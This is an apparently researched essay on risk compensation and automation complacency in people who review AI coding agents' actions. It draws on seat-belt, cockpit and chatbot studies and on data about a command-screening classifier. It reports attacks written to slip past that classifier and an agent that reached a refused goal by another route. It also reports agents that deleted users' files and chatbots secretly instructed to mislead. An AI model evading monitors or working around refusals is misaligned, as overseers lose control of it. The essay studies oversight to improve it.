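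The United States began requiring child-resistant lighters in 1994. Injuries from lighters among children under five then fell by 71% relative to the trend among adults. If the 87% drop in children's ability to work the lighter fairly measures its technical benefit, about a fifth of that benefit did not translate into fewer injuries. Carelessness may not explain all of the shortfall, because the national standard applied to many designs and families kept using old lighters for a while. Injuries among children aged 5 to 17 also fell, by 38%, so there was no sign of the spillover that Viscusi had reported for medicines.

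### When people compensate

Underhill takes four conditions for risk compensation from a review by James Hedlund. People must notice the safeguard, feel protected by it, have something to gain from taking more risk, and have enough control over their behaviour to take it. A driver with a new seat belt may have little opportunity to drive faster because of speed limits, traffic and habit, whereas a parent who finds a safety cap annoying can leave it off at once.

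These conditions help explain why many tests find little compensation, but some tests could also miss it. Underhill gives the example of a cyclist who puts on a helmet, is reminded that she might crash, and rides more slowly. She might have slowed down even more if she had thought about crashing without the helmet. The helmet would then have reduced her caution even though an observer saw her slow down. Cautious people may also be more likely to wear helmets, so a simple comparison of cyclists with and without them can hide compensation.

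A randomised trial doesn't automatically solve the problem. In an ordinary drug trial, nobody knows who received the real drug, so both groups feel equally protected and have no reason to behave differently from each other. A trial of risk compensation has to vary what people believe about their protection. Doing that with a drug already known to work would mean withholding it from some participants or deceiving them, so Underhill thinks the most rigorous tests may not exist.

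She describes an alternative by the law professor Anup Malani, which compares people who received the real treatment in two trials with different odds of receiving it. An AI company could adapt this without lying to anyone. It could tell one group of reviewers that a classifier will run in 90% of their sessions and another group that it will run in 10%, then compare only the sessions in which it ran. Both groups would have the same protection but different beliefs about it, so any difference in reading time would come from those beliefs.

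Asking people whether they would become careless is less reliable. Underhill reports several studies in which people expected others to compensate for a safeguard more than they would themselves. Engineers may similarly expect a classifier to make their colleagues lazy but leave their own habits unchanged.

### Partly automated driving

In partly automated driving, the car steers and keeps its distance while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Unlike a seat belt, this changes the driver's task into supervision, which makes it the closest everyday equivalent to supervising an AI agent. It also meets all four of Hedlund's conditions: the driver feels the system working, feels safer because of it, finds watching an empty motorway tedious, and usually has a phone within reach.

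It also sets a high standard for the supervisor, because attentive drivers are very reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver alone would handle 999 of every 1,000 hazards and the system alone would handle 990. Under the break-even formula, the driver must handle at least nine of the ten hazards the system misses for the combination to be as safe as the driver alone. This requirement doesn't apply to a developer who caught fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does.

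Many such cars monitor the driver, using sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and sound an alarm when the driver seems inattentive. In the precaution model, the alarm penalizes inattention and so counteracts the system's effect on the driver's incentives. But the alarm responds only to what the sensors or camera can measure. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or face the road while thinking about something else.

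A fair test of driver monitoring would measure how well drivers respond to hazards as well as how many alarms they trigger. Fewer alarms after a month could mean that drivers had become more attentive, or that they had learned how long they could look away before the alarm sounded. The test would also need to follow the same drivers for weeks, with the automation on and off, because someone who has used a system for only an hour has little reason to trust it. Even then, a decline in attention could reflect automation complacency rather than a choice to take more risk.

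### How much to expect from a software safeguard

A reasonable starting estimate is that less careful behaviour offsets up to about a fifth of the expected benefit of a conspicuous physical safeguard. That is roughly the worst case for seat belts and the shortfall for lighters. Complete offsets are possible, but the evidence for them comes from the taxi trial and two studies that depend on disputed forecasts. The estimate is a judgement based on a handful of devices, none of which took over the work of checking. It should be higher where all four of Hedlund's conditions hold, and any offset matters more where strangers or children bear the risk.

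Compensation for software safeguards could fall above or below that range. A safeguard that runs silently inside a model should produce almost no compensation, because people cannot relax in response to a filter they don't know about. Claude Code's auto mode, however, meets all of Hedlund's conditions. Developers notice that the prompts have stopped and are free to spend the time on other sessions, so they should compensate more than drivers with seat belts did.

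How strongly developers respond to a classifier may have little to do with how good it is. They have to judge it largely by its reputation, whereas taxi drivers could test their brakes at every junction. Americans called caps and lighters "childproof" even though a lighter could pass its test if up to 15% of young children could work it. A company that says its classifier makes an agent safe may cause the same misunderstanding. Publishing the share of dangerous commands the classifier misses gives developers a reason to keep reading the commands.

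## Experiments on people who check with an automated aid

Unlike seat belts and safety caps, some aids take over part of the checking itself. Psychologists have studied such aids since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with chatbots. Some experiments measure automation complacency, and others measure automation bias, in which people follow an aid when it is wrong or miss problems it fails to flag.

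### Watching a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the instruments, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than the others were.

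An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes such an experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults each watched four meters, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The more reliable version of the routine corrected 14 malfunctions and the less reliable one corrected nine, leaving two or seven for the person. The researchers told participants that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also to focus on steering and fuel. After 40 minutes, people whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures. The detection rate stayed low among people whose routine had constant reliability, although both groups had done about equally well when they watched the meters by hand. When the researchers shut the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability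 group improved but did not catch up.

Among people with a constant routine, those whose routine caught 56% of malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose routine caught 88%. This result fits poorly with the precaution model, which implies that people should watch a bad routine more closely than a good one. However, with only about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people judge an unchanging system early and then stop revising that judgement, whereas a system that keeps changing prevents them from settling on one.

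People can miss many of the routine's failures and still do at least as well with it as without it. Suppose a person working by hand would catch 80% of malfunctions, an invented figure. The better routine corrects 87.5%, so it does better than that person even if nobody watches it. With the worse routine, the person has to catch about 54% of the malfunctions it misses to reach 80% overall.

Complacency also depended on how much else people had to do. When participants in the 1993 experiments had only the instruments to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine was constant or variable. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A developer watching one coding agent is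 therefore at less risk than one who, like Kai, runs several sessions at once.

People can also use the time that automation frees to check other things better. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to software. When the software did the steering, they watched the meters more accurately, though the gain faded with practice. Taking the steering back caused no lasting drop in their performance.

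### The same errors with and without an aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared different kinds of automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked whether people with an aid miss things they would have noticed without it. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the scores in enough detail to work out the aid's net effect.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

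| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The scores for the two kinds of failure are calculated from the published averages. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Any reaction to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, so that row is scored slightly more generously than the first.

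In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid gave five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. The aid gained them about eleven correct responses where it worked and lost them about six on the twelve events where it failed. Skitka and colleagues summarised the experiment as showing that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of those twelve events but not of the full set. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have started to do net harm once it failed on about a fifth of events. At its actual failure rate, it would have done net harm if each error caused by its failures had been more than 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. An aviation accident can easily be that much worse than a missed map marker, so the average score is a poor guide to whether a cockpit should have such an aid.

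The students underestimated the aid, so overrating it does not explain why they missed these events. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who agreed that the aid had allowed them to offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is some of the most direct evidence that an automated checker can weaken a person's sense of duty, as opposed to changing the odds. However, it is only a correlation among about 40 students, who answered the question after the flights, and a student who had simply relied on the aid might also agree that it had let them offload responsibility.

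In a follow-up with 144 students, some flying alone and others in pairs, Skitka tried several remedies. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. Yet pairs did not do significantly better than single students. The second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which may have left little attention to spare. Each student may also have relied on the other, a tendency psychologists call social loafing.

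Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no significant effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify its instructions. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for the group with ordinary training. Learning about the errors did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid misses an event, they have to notice the gauge unprompted.

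Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

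### Following a chatbot's reasoning

A pilot can check a cockpit aid's alert against a gauge, but a chatbot user has to think the problem through to find out whether the chatbot's reasoning is sound. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how often people do this, in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

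Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants in the AI groups could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and argue confidently for the obvious but wrong answer on the others.

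In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it scored 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Pay and time pressure changed these shares.

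| Questions on which people consulted a faulty chatbot | Adopted its answer | Rejected it and were right | Rejected it and were still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| With payment and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |
| With 30 seconds per question | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |

The 73.2% figure covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who found the question hard. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones people tend to give on their own. Someone who thought "10 cents", asked the chatbot and got the same reply counts as having surrendered, but might have made the same mistake alone. The random comparison is better evidence of the faulty chatbot's effect. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, averaged over everyone who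 could have consulted it.

These figures also imply that people would score better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they responded to its answers in the same way however often it was right. Current models answer such questions correctly far more often than that. People would probably check a more reliable chatbot less and so catch a smaller share of its errors, but it would make far fewer of them.

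In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. When these participants consulted a faulty chatbot, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who got neither the pay nor the feedback. Many in the second group could evidently have found the mistake but had not tried, which fits the precaution model better than a loss of skill. The experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the feedback alone would have shown people how unreliable the chatbot was. People who review real AI output seldom learn immediately whether an approval was a mistake, so paying them without such feedback may achieve less.

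Even when motivated by payment and feedback, people did worse with a faulty chatbot available than without one. They answered correctly 64% of the time on a question without a chatbot, but only 46% of the time on questions where a faulty one was available.

A 30-second time limit lowered accuracy on questions answered without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under the limit, frequent users of the chatbot still answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. An employer who expects reviewers to work faster because they have an AI adviser would therefore usually get good results, but unusually bad ones when the adviser is wrong.

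### Adding a safeguard to an AI people already use

Most of these experiments compare people with and without an aid. They show the effect of introducing an automated adviser to a task, but not the effect of adding a safeguard to an AI that people already use. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the aid itself makes the errors, whereas a classifier that screens a coding agent's commands is separate from the agent. People might check the agent less because of the classifier, or they might take each blocked command as a reminder that the agent makes mistakes.

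A direct test would plant errors in an AI's output, tell a random half of its users that a second system screens the output, and compare how many errors each group found before that system removed any. Experiments of this kind are scarce. Skitka's experiments with pairs come close to this design, but the second checker was a person. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) names the suspected problem the "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which people treat an AI's interpretation of a message as a sign of safety and stop assessing the threat themselves. It proposes experiments on sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and using unapproved AI tools, but reports no results.

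The most relevant finding comes from misinformation research. Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling some false headlines as false made the unlabelled ones seem truer, which they called the implied-truth effect. Readers apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

Whether that inference is a mistake depends on which answers the checker has read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If the checker reads all 100 and flags ten of the wrong ones, the error rate among the unflagged answers falls from 20% to 11%, and a user who trusts those answers somewhat more is reasoning correctly. If the checker instead reads only 50 answers and flags all ten errors among them, the 40 that passed contain no errors, but the 50 it didn't read still have an error rate of 20%. A user who sees only flags cannot tell the two groups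 apart and will check the unread answers too little. Marking answers as "checked" or "not checked" would help, provided the checker is accurate.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that adds a checker to chatbots people already use. It sends each exchange to a second AI model, usually from a different company, which looks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. A label under the chatbot's reply then shows either the number of issues or that the checker detected none. Forty-five frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed the extension. It recorded its findings without displaying them for the first week, then displayed them in the second.

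Nearly all users reported becoming more aware of possible harms. One wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But this awareness did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in what they did. The study had no control group, and Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge they cannot attribute changes between the weeks solely to the extension. Users could also earn up to $40 for rating the extension's labels, so they probably gave the labels more attention than ordinary users would.

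The checker flagged 44% of the replies in the second week, mostly for minor concerns. Excluding failed checks, it found nothing wrong with about 1,860 of the 3,503 replies. Some of these reassurances were presumably false, because in testing the checker had agreed with human labels about whether a conversation contained a problem only 75% of the time. An implied-truth effect would appear on these 1,860 replies. Researchers could look for it by comparing how often users questioned or verified them with the rate for similar replies in the first week, when users saw no label. But Elangovan and colleagues classified users' next messages only after flagged replies.

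A warning can also increase people's trust in the AI that displays it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed 303 people working with AI agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often increased trust in the agents, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, though greater trust does not prove that people checked less.

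### Designs that restore checking

Explanations can lead people to accept an AI's wrong answers, even though they seem an obvious way to help people find errors in its reasoning. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Shaw and Nave's chatbot also gave a short rationale for each wrong answer, and people still adopted most of those answers. An explanation written to support an answer gives people who want to save effort a reason to stop checking.

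Other designs interrupt people instead. The computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions with 200 online workers. These are devices, such as checklists or timers, that can keep a person from accepting the AI's suggestion immediately. When the simulated AI was deliberately wrong, people did better with these devices than with explanations, but they disliked them. In Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva warns that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, however much their decisions would improve. He thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept such systems.

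In a related design, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. If a faulty chatbot says the ball costs 10 cents, people who have already worked out that it costs 5 cents will notice the disagreement, but people who wrote down 10 cents will have their mistake confirmed. The design therefore helps most when people can solve the problem but would not otherwise have bothered. It also gives up much of the labour that the AI was supposed to save, because people have to do the work themselves first.

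Buçinca's devices most helped people who were already inclined to think hard. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were also the least likely to adopt a wrong answer. A reluctant reviewer can wait through an interruption without thinking about the decision. Buçinca's group has since built a system that uses probing questions to estimate how much a user relies on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily.

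Interruptions annoy people and take up their time. If a developer approves 200 commands a day, a compulsory ten-second wait for each adds up to 33 minutes. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people's work but let them quickly verify what the agent has done. For a command that deletes files, this could mean showing the list of files next to the warning.

A company could reserve the wait for the 5% of commands that a classifier rates most dangerous, reducing it to under two minutes a day. But developers would then have reason to think the other 95% were safe, and might read them less carefully than if the classifier had marked none. To avoid this, the company could also interrupt for a few randomly chosen commands, which would show how often developers catch errors the classifier misses. Planting some known errors among them would give developers the immediate feedback that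 seems to have helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

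## Records of people reviewing the work of AI agents

Laboratory participants usually lose little by following a faulty aid. Developers who use coding agents have their own projects at stake, and the software records what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers were careless. If only one command in fifty should have been stopped, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands by August, and some users had moved to auto mode, so different people may have been answering the prompts.

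### Commands and plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic infers that people look harder at plans, and they probably do. But someone who rejects a plan may only have thought of a better idea, whereas a command usually carries out work the user has already agreed to. Plans also give people more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file edits are the most informative things agents ask people to approve. Most prompts in commercial tools show much less, often just the raw command on a single line.

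Reviewers can pay close attention and still miss a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show what that code will delete.

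In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

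Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the classifier checks commands that the developers who wrote those rules had already stopped checking. It therefore cannot reduce human checking of those commands.

People may also approve commands without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still keeping to the limit they had set. Developers have less reason to read a request carefully if the agent may get the same result another way after they refuse.

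Reading an AI agent's plan is only a partial substitute for reading its commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A plan to remove old test files may be sensible, but the agent can still do harm by choosing the wrong files.

### What the testers and the classifier missed

Approval rates cannot show how many dangerous commands people approve. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

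The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester stopped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), and the classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%. For commands like these, a developer who kept reading as carefully as the testers did would raise the share stopped by about half a percentage point. By the break-even formula, people could stop reading altogether without lowering the total.

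The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they stopped six. If every command were a separate test, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so the true probability may be higher. The most likely reason for the overlap is that the commands the classifier allowed also looked less alarming to people.

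The overlap makes people a weak backup against an attacker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If people caught only about 5% of those missed attacks, the same share as the testers did, nearly all of them would succeed.

Developers working on their own projects may add more than the testers did. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in Anthropic employees' real sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or a later review had flagged it, so people may well have recognised some of the dangers the classifier missed.

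In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user has an advantage over the classifier in knowing what the request meant. The testers had less of this advantage because they were not working on their own projects and the planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever anyone had asked for. The study therefore provides little evidence about errors that only the person who gave the instruction could recognise.

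Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would explain this decline, but differences between testers might too. If the people who clicked fastest had answered the most prompts by the time the dangerous command appeared, the later group would contain a larger share of careless people. Researchers could check this by planting several dangerous commands in each session and comparing each person's early and late responses.

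The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers probably met the dangerous command fairly early. A developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day might do worse than the average tester. People also catch nothing at this stage when prompts are switched off. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, the overall rate would be about 10%.

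Fatigue is a reason to save prompts for when they matter. Auto mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly tried things that looked risky, and the developer may have answered few prompts, which should limit fatigue. But the developer may also have been working on something else for hours and have little idea what the agent was doing.

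Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer who approves the wrong command can lose a week's work, which might well make developers more careful. But developers' catch rate would have to be about six and a half times the testers' to match the classifier's, and knowing they were being evaluated should already have made the testers somewhat careful. The classifier is probably better than a typical user at stopping obvious dangers, but the result is much less informative about a developer who reads every command on a sensitive system.

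### Checking elsewhere

The tester study compared people to a classifier. It did not measure how closely people check everything else once a classifier is running, and the net effect depends on that.

Records of real sessions reflect whatever adjustments developers make. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as serious harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

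These figures favour auto mode, but they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 per 100,000 sessions against 6.3. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for riskier work. A subtle flaw in the finished code might not appear in these figures.

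Auto mode could weaken checking elsewhere by adding to reviewers' workload. On Anthropic's team and enterprise plans, auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone else often reviews. If reviewers' total hours stay the same, each change gets about 20% less review time. Part of the difference may arise because busier developers adopted auto mode first, in which case their reviewers already had the extra work.

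Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. They found no sign that people who checked one less closely checked the other more closely. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, which was not a significant difference.

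Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of a development activity and a safeguard, and found no significant relationship between autonomy and use of the safeguard in any of them. They concluded that developers who grant more autonomy do not add safeguards to make up for it. The result is also mild evidence against risk compensation, which should lead people with more safeguards to give their agents more freedom. But cautious developers may both install safeguards and supervise their agents closely, which would hide any risk compensation.

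Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of changes to the code, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. All of these findings rely on developers' own descriptions of their habits.

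Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed what people did after an agent's code passed an automated check. Thirty-six participants used a coding agent to write Python functions, and each function had to pass the check before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality. On a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the check would not detect.

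Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Evidently, telling people that a safeguard is incomplete does not ensure that they will find the defects it misses. But every participant had the check, so the study cannot show whether passing the check made anyone less careful.

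A failed check led participants to fix more hidden defects only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 when the check had failed on the task immediately before, but one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may also have helped.

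People may also question an AI's work less when it looks finished, even if no safeguard has approved it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. About 12% produced something like a document, an app or code. In these conversations, users were more likely than in others to specify what they wanted but less likely to evaluate what they got. The share who identified missing context was 5.2 percentage points lower, the share who checked facts 3.7 points lower, and the share who questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 points lower.

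These differences are modest, and they may partly reflect checking that happens outside the conversation, such as running an app to test it. Factual accuracy also matters less for the layout of a web page than for a legal analysis. The figures are therefore weak evidence that a polished appearance makes people less careful.

### Reviewers who see more agent code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. The 11,429 reviews span about seven months in 2025, long enough to see whether the reviewers' habits changed.

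The researchers ordered the reviews by how many each person had already done and divided them into tenths. The approval rate was 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Over the same range, reviewers' comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

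The reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals. The four agents that account for nearly all the reviews received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

They nevertheless favour habituation, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents than for people. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have become more lenient about everything, but this does not count against the rival explanation that the agents' code improved, which would also raise approval for agents alone.

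Approval also depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date. This is better evidence that the reviewers changed, because the effect of improvements to the agents would depend on the date. But reviewers gained experience as the seven months passed, so the statistics can only partly separate the two effects. Experience could also teach reviewers to recognise good agent code more quickly. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewing did not become easier for that reason.

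Yu and colleagues treat the decline in comments as their main sign that people were inspecting less. But reviewers write less when they have nothing to object to, so the decline is also roughly what one would expect if they were finding fewer problems. If approvals never came with comments, the higher approval rate alone would have lowered the average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Some approvals presumably do include comments, so the approval rate probably does not explain the whole decline.

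The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the rise suggests a growing backlog but does not show how long anyone spent reading. A record of bugs found later in approved code would be more useful, because approved changes should have contained more bugs over time if reviewers had merely become lax, but not if the agents had improved enough to justify the extra approvals.

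Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If still uncertain after a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The GitHub reviewers' behaviour matched these attitudes in January 2025, when they approved agents' code less often than people's, but by June it no longer did. Reviewers can sincerely hold a standard and still apply it less strictly after many reviews, or they can keep the same standard and approve more because the code has improved.

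### Automated tests and review bots

No safeguard was introduced during the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, so any habituation there came from repetition. Software projects had been adding automated checks to human review for years before AI agents arrived. Their records come closest to showing what happens when a safeguard is added to checking that people already do.

Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis CI, a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. After the projects adopted it, people discussed pull requests less, although contributors updated them as often as before. This suggests that reviewers did not use the time they saved to discuss harder problems that tests cannot assess.

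The steady number of updates is some reassurance that reviewers kept finding problems. If they had stopped and nothing had replaced them, contributors would have had fewer corrections to make. However, contributors also make corrections when tests fail, so tests could have found more problems and reviewers fewer while the total stayed the same.

Review bots post automated comments on each pull request. In *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues examined 1,466 open-source projects in the year before and the year after each adopted a bot. Almost all the bots reported test coverage, the share of a project's code that its tests run. After adoption, projects accepted more pull requests and rejected fewer, and people commented less on the accepted ones.

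The decline was very small. The published coefficients imply that comments on accepted changes first rose by about 2%, then fell by about 0.3% a month relative to the earlier trend. They would have dropped below that trend after about six months and been about 2% below it after a year. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021), a later version with 1,194 projects, found a slightly larger initial rise and a slower decline. By that estimate, comments were roughly in line with the old trend a year after a project adopted the bot. The number of comments therefore gives little evidence that the bots weakened human review.

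For the later version, the researchers also asked 12 open-source developers what might explain the results. Most of the explanations were benign. One developer remembered a maintainer who constantly had to point out missing tests until the bot took over. Another thought people might become "a bit overdependent on bots", and a third said that maintainers "ask fewer questions". Since the interviewees were explaining a finding they had just heard, their answers are better treated as hypotheses than as independent evidence for it.

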